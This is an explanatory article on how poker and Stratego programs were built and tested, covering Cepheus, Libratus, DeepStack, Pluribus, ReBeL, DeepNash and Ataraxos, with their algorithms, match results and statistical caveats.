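The finished strategy was exploitable for 0.986 thousandths of a *big blind* per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. To judge whether that was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always making the best possible reply. If that person won an average of one thousandth of a big blind per hand, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of bad luck leaving them behind at the end. The researchers therefore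 call the game "essentially" solved.

Cepheus played the current strategy from its final iteration instead of the average strategy, because the average turned out to be more exploitable. With CFR+, the current strategy often converges too.

A program can also lose a match narrowly and still be highly exploitable. Hyperborean 2009, an earlier program from the same university, lost only 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus, but an opponent that exploited it perfectly could have won 441 thousandths. Cepheus won much less because it plays an equilibrium strategy and doesn't look for weaknesses.

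### Why a table of regrets cannot hold Stratego

Basic CFR keeps a table with an entry for every action at every information set. In Stratego, a player can arrange their pieces in $1.4 \times 10^{33}$ ways, and each arrangement is a separate information set before anyone has moved. That is about $10^{20}$ times as many information sets as in all of limit hold'em, and the table would also need entries for every later position.

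Faster computation doesn't solve this. In *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) rewrote CFR as matrix operations for graphics processors and made it up to 3,413 times as fast as a standard C++ version, but they note that the speedup doesn't necessarily let it solve larger games. Sampling reduces the work in each iteration, but a program that learns separately at each information set would still almost never see the same Stratego arrangement twice.

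Poker programs can shrink the table by grouping hands with similar chances of winning. Stratego arrangements are much harder to group, because the value of a piece depends on where it stands, what surrounds it and what the opponent has already seen. Perolat and colleagues add that Stratego doesn't break down into manageable parts as easily as poker does.

Alternatively, a neural network can replace the table and apply what it learns in one position to similar ones. Some versions of CFR do this. DeepNash and Ataraxos also use neural networks, but they learn by a different method.

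## How did Libratus and Pluribus beat professional poker players?

No-limit hold'em is also too large for a table of regrets. The limit game that Cepheus solved has about $10^{13}$ decision points, while the heads-up no-limit game has about $10^{161}$, mostly because a player can bet any whole number of dollars. In 2015, a team of professionals beat the no-limit program Claudico by 0.091 big blinds per hand, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017). In January 2017, Libratus beat four specialists at the same game by a wider margin. It solved a simplified version of the game in advance and then, during each hand, solved the rest of that hand in much more detail.

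### A simplified game

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* describes Libratus's three modules. The first shrinks the game, a step researchers call *abstraction*. A $100 bet differs little from a $101 bet, so the simplified game includes only some bet sizes. Most of these were simple fractions or multiples of the pot, and Brown and Sandholm based them roughly on what earlier top programs had bet.

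The module also groups similar hands, such as two flushes (five cards of one suit) that differ only in whether a king or a queen is the highest card. Libratus did not group hands in the first two betting rounds. In the third round, it sorted 55 million combinations of private and shared cards into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth, 2.4 billion into 1.25 million.

Libratus then played the simplified game against itself, using a version of Monte Carlo CFR that usually skipped actions whose regret was already very negative. Skipping them made the computation about three times as fast. This self-play produced a *blueprint strategy*, a plan for the whole game that is detailed in the early rounds and rough in the later ones.

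The blueprint alone did not beat Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. It lost by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a margin of error of 15. With the second module added, Libratus won by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its closest rivals by only 12 and 24.

### Solving the rest of the hand during play

From the third betting round onwards, Libratus stopped following the blueprint. It built a finer model of the rest of the hand, called a *subgame*, and solved it with a version of CFR+. A subgame includes every pair of private cards that either player could hold, so its solution covers how often to bluff as well as what to do with the best hands.

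Solving a subgame is difficult because the right strategy depends on which hands the opponent would have brought into it. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives a small example. One player secretly chooses heads or tails, and the other then guesses. The first player pays the guesser 1 if both chose heads, 2 if both chose tails, and nothing if they differ. At equilibrium, each player chooses heads two-thirds of the time, and the guesser earns 2/3 on average.

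Suppose the guesser solves only the second half of this game, assuming the hider has followed the equilibrium. Guessing heads and guessing tails both earn 2/3, so every strategy looks equally good, including always guessing heads. But if the guesser always guesses heads, the hider can switch to tails and pay nothing. This is *unsafe* solving, because it relies on a fixed belief about what the opponent did earlier.

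*Safe* solving changes the subgame so that the hider, after choosing heads or tails, can either go on to the guess or end the game by paying a fixed 2/3. If the guesser says heads with probability $q$, a hider who goes on pays $q$ on average after choosing heads and $2(1-q)$ after choosing tails. One of these amounts is below 2/3 unless $q$ is exactly 2/3, so solving the changed subgame gives the guesser's equilibrium strategy.

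Libratus did the same with poker hands. In its subgame, the opponent receives a random hand and can either play on or take what that hand was worth under the blueprint. Libratus therefore had to find a strategy that gave the opponent little reason to play on, whatever the hand. Brown and Sandholm prove that if the estimated hand values are off by at most $\Delta$, the resulting strategy is at most $2\Delta$ more exploitable than the best strategy that changes only the subgames. Libratus also put less weight on defending against hands that a sensible opponent would have folded, such as a two and a seven of different suits.

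They tested the idea on three cut-down versions of hold'em, small enough that they could measure exploitability exactly. They reported it in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Safe solving improved the strategy in all three games. Unsafe solving did best in one of them but made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable in another. Libratus used unsafe solving once per hand, when it reached the third betting round, and safe solving after that.

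Opponents can also bet amounts that the simplified game leaves out. Earlier programs rounded such a bet to the nearest size in the simplified game. If those sizes are $100 and $200, rounding works for a $101 bet but not for a $150 one. Libratus instead solved a new subgame that included the actual bet, and repeated this for each further bet that was left out. In a small test game, this *nested* solving cut exploitability from 1,465 thousandths to 119 thousandths.

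### Overnight repairs

In the first two rounds, Libratus usually played from the blueprint, so it still had to round unexpected bets. The third module, the *self-improver*, reduced the errors from rounding. At the end of each day of the match, it chose three first-round bet sizes based on how often the professionals had used them and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. It then computed responses to them overnight. If a computation had converged well enough by morning, the module added the new response to the blueprint.

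Brown and Sandholm contrast Libratus's self-improver with the usual way of learning from an opponent, which is to model the opponent's mistakes and exploit them. That approach makes the learner exploitable too. The self-improver mostly looked for weaknesses in Libratus's own strategy, and its fixes would work against anyone who made the same bets.

### The January 2017 match

Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, specialists in heads-up poker, played Libratus for 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh. Over 120,000 hands, Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand and finished ahead of each player individually. If the hands are treated as independent, a result this good would happen by luck in about 2 of every 10,000 matches between equally skilled players.

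At stakes of $50/$100, the big blind is $100, so 147 thousandths of that is $14.70 a hand, or about $1.76 million over the match. Moravčík and colleagues write that professionals consider 50 thousandths ($5 a hand) a sizeable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750 ($75). Spice (2017), in *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI*, puts the total at more than $1.8 million in chips, slightly more than the published rate implies. The players didn't have to pay their losses. They shared a $200,000 prize pool, with $20,000 guaranteed to each and the rest divided by how well they did relative to one another.

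### How much came from the professionals

Because of these overnight repairs, Brown and Sandholm's statement that Libratus used no human data isn't strictly true of the program that finished the match. But the program took at most three bet sizes a night from the professionals' play.

One version of the self-improver did rely on the opponents' habits. Normally, the overnight calculation included a standard bet size alongside the new one, so that it didn't assume the opponent would always bet the new amount. This version left out the standard size, which Brown and Sandholm call riskier and "even exploitative". Libratus used the result only if an opponent chose the new bet size most of the time.

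The match score combines the effects of all three modules, so it can't be used to measure how much the repairs helped. But the bluffing came from the blueprint and the subgame solving, not the repairs. Those two modules also beat Baby Tartanian8, which gave Libratus no human bets to learn from.

### DeepStack

A few weeks before the Libratus match, another program beat professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. At each decision, DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, solves the game a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate what every possible hand is worth beyond that point. Unlike Libratus, it has no blueprint. Moravčík and colleagues trained its two main networks on 11 million randomly generated poker situations, with no human games.

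The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries, who played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. DeepStack won by 0.486 big blinds per hand after an adjustment for luck. Only 11 players completed the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of those players by a statistically significant margin.

DeepStack's winning margin was more than three times Libratus's, but its opponents were different. Brown and Sandholm point out that they didn't specialize in heads-up poker, and that nobody had shown DeepStack beating the earlier programs. DeepStack's opponents also played for much smaller cash prizes, which went only to the top three finishers. The margins therefore don't show which program was stronger.

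### Pluribus and the six-player game

Libratus always solved subgames to the end of the hand. With six players, that takes far too much computing, so Pluribus had to look only part of the way ahead and estimate how the hand would go from there. The rock-paper-scissors example showed why giving each stopping point a fixed score fails: opponents can change their strategy in response.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) dealt with this by letting every player choose among four ways to play the rest of the hand: the blueprint, a version of it that leans towards folding, one that leans towards calling and one that leans towards raising. To make the folding version, Pluribus multiplies every folding probability in the blueprint by five, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the blueprint folds 25 per cent of the time, calls 50 per cent and raises 25 per cent, the folding version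 folds 62.5 per cent of the time, calls 25 per cent and raises 12.5 per cent.

Suppose Pluribus evaluates a plan to bet only with its best hands. In the search, opponents can respond by switching to the version of their strategy that folds more, so the plan earns little. The search therefore favours plans that do well whichever version the opponents choose.

Pluribus also tracks the probability that each player, including itself, holds each of the 1,326 possible hands, as judged by an observer who can't see the players' private cards. Before acting, it computes how it would play every hand it could hold, so that its bluffs and its bets with strong hands are part of the same strategy, and then it plays the hand it was dealt.

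To update those probabilities, Pluribus assumes that opponents have played as it would have played in their seats. This is unsafe solving, which carries the risks seen in Libratus's tests. Brown and Sandholm reduced the risk by always solving from the start of the current betting round, in case opponents had already departed from the expected strategy during that round. They chose this form of unsafe solving because it was about four times as fast as the safe alternatives and tended to win more in practice.

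Pluribus computed its blueprint with Monte Carlo CFR, using the weighting from Linear CFR in the early stages. This took eight days on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent in the cloud. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) puts the total at 12,400 core-hours, compared with about 15 million for Libratus.

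Pluribus could use a much rougher blueprint than Libratus because it worked out the details by searching during play. In each betting round after the first, its blueprint sorted all hands into 200 groups, while Libratus had used millions. During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors and took about 20 seconds a hand against copies of itself, roughly twice as fast as professionals play.

### How Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus

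In poker, luck can hide a large difference in skill even over 10,000 hands. The researchers therefore used AIVAT, a method that removes some of the luck from the score. If Pluribus receives a pair of aces, AIVAT subtracts roughly what aces usually earn. It also corrects for Pluribus's own random choices, such as whether it bluffed on a particular hand. It can't do this for the human players, because nobody knows what probabilities they were using. The adjusted score is correct on average even if the estimates of what hands earn are poor. AIVAT cut the variance about ninefold, which made the margin of error about a third as large.

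In the first experiment, thirteen professionals, each with more than $1 million in winnings, played 10,000 hands over 12 days, with five of them at a time facing one copy of Pluribus. They shared $50,000 according to their results. They knew which player was Pluribus and could track how it played, but they knew one another only by aliases. Pluribus won an average of 47.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 25), or $4.77 a hand with blinds of $50 and $100.

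The second experiment put one professional at a table with five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, who have both won several major tournaments, each played 5,000 hands. Across all 10,000 hands, they lost an average of 32.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. The copies couldn't collude because each used the same fixed strategy and had no information about who its opponents were. Facebook AI (2019) added a third player, Linus Loeliger, after Brown and Sandholm had submitted their paper. Many consider him the best in the world at this form of poker.

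| Opponents | Hands | Pluribus's margin, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents, not whether it was worse. The p-value was 0.028 for the first experiment and 0.014 for Elias and Ferguson together. With a two-tailed test, which the DeepStack team used, the first p-value would have been about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But Pluribus came out ahead in both experiments, and two such results would be very unlikely if it were no better than its opponents.

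The result against Loeliger is too close to show whether he or Pluribus was the better player. We also can't rank the individual professionals from the first experiment. Six of the thirteen finished with a positive score, but they were also winning money from one another, and the margins of error were very large.

The players in the first experiment completed 13 more hands than planned, which Brown and Sandholm left out of the analysis. Including just those 13 hands would have raised Pluribus's average from 47.7 to 50.9. The higher average implies a p-value of 0.021, which is the figure Facebook AI gives for this experiment instead of 0.028.

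### What Pluribus did differently

Early in training, Pluribus often entered a hand by just calling the big blind, which is known as *limping*. It gradually stopped limping, except from the seat that has already paid half of the big blind. This part of its strategy matched what professionals had long advised.

Pluribus used *donk betting* far more often than the professionals did. Donk betting means calling at the end of one betting round and then opening the next round with a bet. Conventional wisdom treats it as a mistake because it seldom seems to make strategic sense. Michael Gagliano, who played in the first experiment, said Pluribus made several plays that humans don't make at all, especially in its choice of bet sizes.

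A program trained on human games would have been unlikely to learn donk bets, which experts avoid. Pluribus's use of them is therefore good evidence that it found its strategy on its own, but it doesn't prove that every donk bet it made was right.

Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was its use of mixed strategies. Professionals try to randomise too, he said, but most people can't do it consistently. Ferguson found it hard to work out what Pluribus was holding, and praised how much it won with good hands.

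### What "superhuman" means here

According to Facebook AI, researchers usually call a program superhuman if it beats people, including top professionals, in the long run. Libratus clearly met that standard against four specialists, and Pluribus met it against groups of professionals, though the evidence for Pluribus is less certain. Neither result means the program is unbeatable.

With six players, an equilibrium strategy isn't guaranteed to avoid losing on average, even in theory. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player works out an equilibrium independently and takes their place in it, they probably won't end up evenly spaced. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any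 equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

Brown and Sandholm therefore judged Pluribus by its results. Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II also beat top players, until people learned how to beat them. The professionals had 12 days to look for weaknesses in Pluribus, which is a reasonable test but not a long one. They were also told not to collude, so the experiment doesn't show how Pluribus would do against five people working together. Poker's rules forbid collusion and leave few chances for it, whereas alliances are central to Diplomacy.

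In the two-player game, a program can win matches and still have enormous weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling (2016) showed this in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* with a method called *local best response*. The tester can look up how the program would play every hand it might hold, and uses this to calculate how likely each hand is after each action. The tester then chooses the most profitable immediate move, assuming nobody will bet again. Since the tester is playing legal poker, a perfect opponent could win at least as much as it does.

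Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including those placed second and third in 2016. The tester won more than three big blinds per hand from each of them. They would have lost only a quarter as much by folding every hand. Most of the losses came from the programs' grouping of hands, since the tester still won heavily when it used only bet sizes they had prepared for. Match results were a poor guide to these weaknesses, as Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition but was more exploitable.

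DeepStack did much better. When Moravčík and colleagues ran the same test on it, the tester lost at least 350 thousandths of a big blind a hand. But a program can have weaknesses that this test doesn't find. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that didn't group hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. When the tester kept to those sizes, it lost 536 thousandths a hand, although a perfect opponent with the same restriction would have won 90.

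Neither team tested Libratus. It was probably less exploitable than the competition programs, because it considered each hand separately during play and calculated a response to unusual bets in the later rounds. The results from the small games support this, but they don't measure how exploitable Libratus was in the full game. Outsiders can't easily check, because Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode for Libratus and Pluribus but withheld the code, on the grounds that people play poker for money.

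### ReBeL, Student of Games and the state of poker AI in 2026

Libratus and Pluribus computed their blueprints without search and used search only during play. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, used search in both training and play. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to do both in poker.

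"Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games" explains the idea behind the program ReBeL with a simple card game. Each player receives one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a second version, the players can't see their own cards. Instead, they announce how likely they would be to take each action with every possible card, and a referee who can see the cards uses those probabilities to pick an action. Everyone can then calculate the same probability for each card in each player's hand. The best strategy is the same in both versions, but in the second, no player knows anything that the others don't.

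This turns poker into something like chess, except that a position consists of the public actions and a list of probabilities (104 of them in this example) instead of pieces on a board. ReBeL learns through self-play how much such positions are worth, and uses those values in its search. DeepStack's network also estimated the value of such positions, but it learned from random ones. Brown and colleagues compare that to learning Go by placing stones at random, because most of the positions would never come up in real play.

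ReBeL provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game. It also beat a top professional at heads-up no-limit hold'em by a statistically significant margin, while using far less built-in poker knowledge than earlier programs. *Student of Games* (2023), whose authors include six members of the DeepStack team, went further by using one learning algorithm for both perfect- and imperfect-information games. It learned chess and Go as well as poker.

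Much of the research has since moved on to games with too much hidden information for a program to list every possibility, as it can in poker. For such games, Kubicek and colleagues train a neural network to generate plausible hidden situations, then keep training the program's strategy during play for the current situation. In a version of Battleship, a program with this extra training won more than 80 per cent of its games against one without it.

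Their only poker test was Leduc hold'em, the six-card research game. The extra training made weak strategies much less exploitable, but the safe version of the method seemed to make the strongest one slightly worse, probably because of errors in its estimates. They could calculate exploitability exactly only in small games like this one, so they had to rely on head-to-head matches in large ones.

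## How was Stratego learned from scratch?

The poker programs depended on a table of regrets, a list of every hand the opponent could hold, or both. Stratego is too big for either. Two teams instead trained neural networks through self-play. Perolat and colleagues at DeepMind built DeepNash, and Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos. A program that keeps improving against its current self can end up cycling through the same strategies. CFR handles this problem by averaging, and both teams had to deal with it too.

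### Why the poker methods did not scale

Although Monte Carlo CFR only has to sample the game, it is poorly suited to Stratego because dividing payoffs by their sampling probabilities causes problems in long games. A poker hand lasts only a few actions, while a Stratego game often takes hundreds of moves. If a player made 200 moves and chose each with a probability of one half, the algorithm would multiply the result by $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, and a few samples would outweigh all the others.

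Computing the average strategy is another obstacle. A program that stores its strategy in a table can keep a running sum of the probabilities at each decision, but one that uses neural networks has to store every past network or train another to imitate the average. Perolat and colleagues note that the imitation introduces errors.

Poker-style search also fails, because the opponent has too many possible arrangements to list. Gabriele Farina, the senior researcher on Ataraxos, told Zewe that techniques developed for games like poker "definitely could not scale in this setting".

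### Why self-play goes round in circles

In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, the matcher, wins 1 if the choices are the same and loses 1 if they differ. The opponent gets the opposite payoff. At equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time.

Suppose both start by playing mostly heads. The opponent does better with tails and shifts towards it. The matcher follows to tails, so the opponent goes back to heads, and the matcher follows again. Each change improves a player's results against the other's current strategy, but neither player gets closer to an even mix.

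The same can happen with bluffing in Stratego. If a program often chases strong pieces with weak ones, its copy learns to attack the chasers. Bluffing then stops working, so the program stops doing it. The copy then stops attacking the chasers, and bluffing works again.

Teams working on StarCraft, Dota and Capture the Flag had stabilized self-play by training against past versions of the program, adding rewards for intermediate progress or using human games. Perolat's team wanted a method that needed none of these techniques and was backed by a proof.

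### Regularized Nash Dynamics

DeepNash's algorithm, *Regularized Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD), pulls both players towards a reference strategy until their strategies stop changing. It then uses those strategies as the new reference and starts again.

The pull comes from a change to the rewards. Suppose a player takes an action that they currently choose with probability $p$ and that the reference chooses with probability $q$. For the opponent's action, the same two probabilities are $p'$ and $q'$. Perolat and colleagues change the player's ordinary reward, $u$, to

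$$u - \eta\log\frac{p}{q} + \eta\log\frac{p'}{q'},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the pull. Players pay a penalty for an action that they choose more often than the reference does, and earn a bonus for one that they choose less often. Whatever one player pays, the other receives, so the game is still zero-sum.

For example, suppose $\eta$ is 0.2 and the reference plays heads 99.9 per cent of the time. A player who currently plays heads and tails equally often receives a bonus of 0.14 for each heads and a penalty of 1.24 for each tails. The ordinary reward is never more than 1, so this pushes the player strongly towards heads.

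The strategies then change according to the *replicator dynamics*, a rule from evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{dp(a)}{d\tau} = p(a)\Big[Q(a) - \sum_{b} p(b)\,Q(b)\Big].$$

Here $\tau$ is time, $p(a)$ is the probability that the player chooses action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is that action's average reward, including the bonuses and penalties. The bracket compares $Q(a)$ with the average for the player's current mix, so actions that do better than average become more common. With the ordinary rewards, the players' strategies circle the equilibrium of matching pennies forever. With the changed rewards, they approach a single fixed point, and a measure of the remaining distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\eta\tau}$.

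The fixed point isn't an equilibrium of the real game, because the reference still distorts it. R-NaD therefore replaces the reference with the fixed point and repeats the process. In their matching pennies example, Perolat and colleagues start with both players choosing heads 99.9 per cent of the time, and report the result of the first round. The later rounds below come from solving the same equations.

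| | Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| First reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |
| After round 4 | 50% | 50% |

A larger $\eta$ makes each round settle faster, but it also leaves the fixed point closer to the reference, so the algorithm may need more rounds. The fixed points provably approach the equilibrium if the algorithm calculates each one exactly. The algorithm uses the last strategy, without averaging it with earlier ones.

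### From pennies to DeepNash

DeepNash applies the same three steps with a neural network, which it updates from sampled games. The network receives the positions of DeepNash's own pieces, the last 40 moves, and whatever the rules imply about each side's hidden pieces. It learns to place the pieces, choose which one to move and where, and predict who will win.

The proof doesn't apply to this version, which only approximates each fixed point. Nobody has measured how exploitable DeepNash is either, because that would require finding the best reply to it, which is impractical in a game this large.

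Training took 7.21 million updates, each based on 768 games, or about 5.5 billion games in total. DeepNash changed its reference every 10,000 updates at first and every 100,000 later.

The trained network still gave every legal move, even a disastrous one, at least a tiny probability. A player with a one in a thousand chance of a disastrous move each turn has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one over 1,000 turns, and an opponent could move pieces back and forth until that happened. DeepNash therefore drops moves with a probability below 3 per cent and rounds the remaining probabilities.

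Testing by former champion Vincent de Boer led to a safeguard against blunders, which affected fewer than 1.5 per cent of DeepNash's turns in the games against humans described below.

### Expert level, but not superhuman

In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42. This put it third in both the site's 2022 ranking and its all-time ranking, which goes back to 2002.

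DeepNash also played eight existing Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against. It won all 30 games against each of two former computer champions, Probe and Master of the Flag. Against each of the other six, it won between 97.1 and 100 per cent of 800 games. Several of its losses came against a program that attacked early with a high-ranking piece, a risky plan that usually failed.

Win rates against the programs DeepNash played can't distinguish an expert from a champion. Ataraxos later won 97 to 99 games out of 100 against five of them, about as many as DeepNash did.

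Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) prematurely announced, in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, that AI had mastered the game. Their program, DeepNash, had reached expert level, but two players on Gravon still ranked above it, and many of the strongest had stopped playing there. Sokota and colleagues point out that Gravon's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep exploiting it.

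De Boer expected DeepNash to do very well at the human world championship. At the 2023 championship, it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it, including Pim Niemeijer, who later played Ataraxos.

### DeepNash's bluffs

Perolat's team describes three bluffs from the games on Gravon.

In the first, DeepNash had lost its only 9, and one of its human opponent's pieces was known to be an 8. DeepNash chased the 8 with a piece the opponent hadn't identified. Only DeepNash's 10 could still capture an 8 and survive, so the human apparently concluded that this piece was the 10. They lured it to a square beside their Spy, which can capture a 10 if it attacks first. But when the Spy attacked, the piece was a Scout, one of DeepNash's least valuable pieces, and the human lost the Spy. DeepNash's real 10 was now safe from the only piece that could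 have attacked it and survived.

In the second bluff, DeepNash instead used a strong piece, moving its unidentified 10 towards the opponent's 10. The opponent seems to have taken it for a weaker piece, perhaps a Spy on its way to attack, and attacked it with an 8, which lost. DeepNash profited because the opponent suspected a bluff, as A does with strong hands in the betting game.

In the third, longer bluff, DeepNash moved an unidentified Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it looked like the Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash's 7 captured a 5, which also kept the bluff going, because the 5 could otherwise have captured the Scout and revealed that it wasn't the Spy.

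DeepNash also passed up captures to keep its pieces hidden. In one game, it could have taken a 6 with its 9, but the battle would have revealed the 9. Its strategy gave the capture zero probability and chose among three other moves. In another game, DeepNash was behind by a 7 and an 8, but it had identified the opponent's 10, 9, two 7s and an 8, while the opponent had identified none of DeepNash's remaining pieces. DeepNash's network estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent, and it won.

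These are selected examples, and Perolat and colleagues infer the opponents' beliefs from their moves. The games show that DeepNash could bluff, whether or not that counts as deception, but they don't show how often its bluffs succeeded.

### How Ataraxos learned

Ataraxos appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in *Nature* on 30 September 2026. Like DeepNash, it uses a pull towards a reference strategy to stop self-play from cycling through strategies. DeepNash keeps the strength of the pull constant and changes the reference, while Ataraxos keeps the reference fixed and gradually weakens the pull. When Ataraxos is choosing a move, the reference is to pick a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random.

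In training iteration $t$, the strength of this pull is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{0.05}{t^{0.3}}.$$

Over roughly 42,000 iterations, the strength of the pull toward random play fell from 0.05 to about 0.002. The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, fell to a twentieth of its starting value. Sokota and colleagues call this *dynamically damped self-play*. Early on, the strong pull prevents circling even though the updates are large. Later, a strong pull would make the program play too randomly, so the pull is weak and small updates keep the learning stable instead.

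When the researchers weakened the pull too slowly, Ataraxos didn't reach its full strength. When they weakened it too quickly, the program improved fast at first but soon stopped randomising enough, after which it had trouble learning more and was often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos uses one network to set up the pieces and another to move them. The setup network fills the 40 starting squares one at a time, taking account of the pieces already placed. The move network plays from the resulting positions, and both networks learn from the results of the games. The researchers trained the move network only on the moves that made the most difference to its predictions, which were a quarter or less of the total. This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster and, to their surprise, produced a stronger player.

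A third network, the *belief network*, learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on games between copies of the finished program, where the hidden pieces are known. It predicts one piece at a time, and each prediction depends on the earlier ones, so it won't give the opponent two Marshals. Because it is trained on no human games, its predictions reflect how Ataraxos itself would have arranged and moved the pieces. To help it handle opponents who play differently, the researchers used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

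### Search as one more update

DeepNash hardly looked ahead, but Ataraxos searches before every move:

1. The belief network generates a sample of possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. For each arrangement and each legal move, Ataraxos makes the move and lets the move network play both sides for another 39 moves. It does this about 1,000 times in total.
3. The move network estimates who is winning in each final position, and Ataraxos averages the estimates for each legal move.
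4. Ataraxos uses these averages to adjust its strategy for the current position, then chooses a move at random according to the new probabilities.

The last step is the same kind of update that the program made during training. If $\hat q(a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, the new probability is

$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a) \propto \left[e^{\hat q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\alpha}\,\pi_\theta(a)^{\beta}\right]^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}},$$

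where $\rho$ is the random reference, $\pi_\theta$ is the move network's strategy, $\alpha$ is 0.002 and $\beta$ is 0.02. Suppose there are only two moves, and the network and the reference both give them equal probabilities. If the search finds that one wins a percentage point more often, Ataraxos will play it 71 per cent of the time. It therefore favours the better move without becoming completely predictable.

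Ataraxos avoids the problem that stopped the poker methods by sampling likely arrangements instead of listing every possible one. Its search took about 1.26 seconds per move on one graphics processor, so it played faster than people do.

### The match against Niemeijer

Niemeijer has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks, which gave him time to prepare between games. He knew the program wouldn't adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

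Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85 per cent if draws count as half a win. Max Roelofs, a three-time runner-up at the world championship, says margins between top players are normally very thin because everyone has to take risks. Anyone can replay the games in the Ataraxos archive.

If the games were independent, two equally good players would produce such a one-sided result fewer than 3 times in 10,000. Sokota and colleagues caution that the games weren't independent, because people change their approach from one game to the next, so the figure is only a rough guide. But only Niemeijer could adapt, which de Boer considered a large handicap for Ataraxos, so the result probably doesn't overstate the program's strength.

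A single opponent could also have had a style that suited Ataraxos. In August 2025, Ataraxos played visitors to the Stratego World Championship and won 38 of 40 games. These were demonstration games open to any visitor, so they tested the program against varied opponents more than against the very best players.

Players noticed that Ataraxos used some common bluffs less often than humans do, but also tried bluffs that humans consider too risky. Its pieces were harder to identify from how they moved. It often put the Flag in a back corner, which people consider difficult to defend, and surrounded it with Bombs only about two-thirds of the time. Much of this comes from players' impressions, but, as with Pluribus's donk bets, a program would be unlikely to learn it by copying experts.

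### Barrage Stratego

The researchers trained another version of Ataraxos for *Barrage Stratego*, in which each side has only eight pieces. Sokota's team says good play in Barrage involves more risk and bluffing. They tested the program in 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players, all of whom had won the Barrage world championship twice.

| Opponent | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws |
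|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg | Without search | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot | Without search | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer | Without search | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The first three series used no search because the belief network wasn't ready. The 26–21 result against Niemeijer could easily have been luck, but the combined record could not, though the same caution about treating games as independent applies. Niemeijer did worse in his second series even though he had already played 50 games against the program's setups, which suggests the search helped. The same general method also set new records at the cooperative card game Hanabi.

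### Which parts mattered

The researchers used Elo ratings to measure how much the search contributed in full Stratego. A 100-point Elo lead corresponds to a score of about 64 per cent.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| No search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Looks 10 moves ahead instead of 40 | 2189 |
| Assumes the opponent set up and moved at random | 2148 |
| No pull towards the move network during search | 1733 |

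The program was strong even without search. Search added 123 points, equivalent to a score of about 67 per cent against the version without it. Replacing the belief network with a cruder guess lost more than half of that gain, though the exact share is uncertain because the margins of error are wide.

Removing the pull towards the move network left Ataraxos weaker than if it hadn't searched at all. The search assumes that the opponent plays like the move network, so without the pull it exploited quirks of that network that other opponents didn't share.

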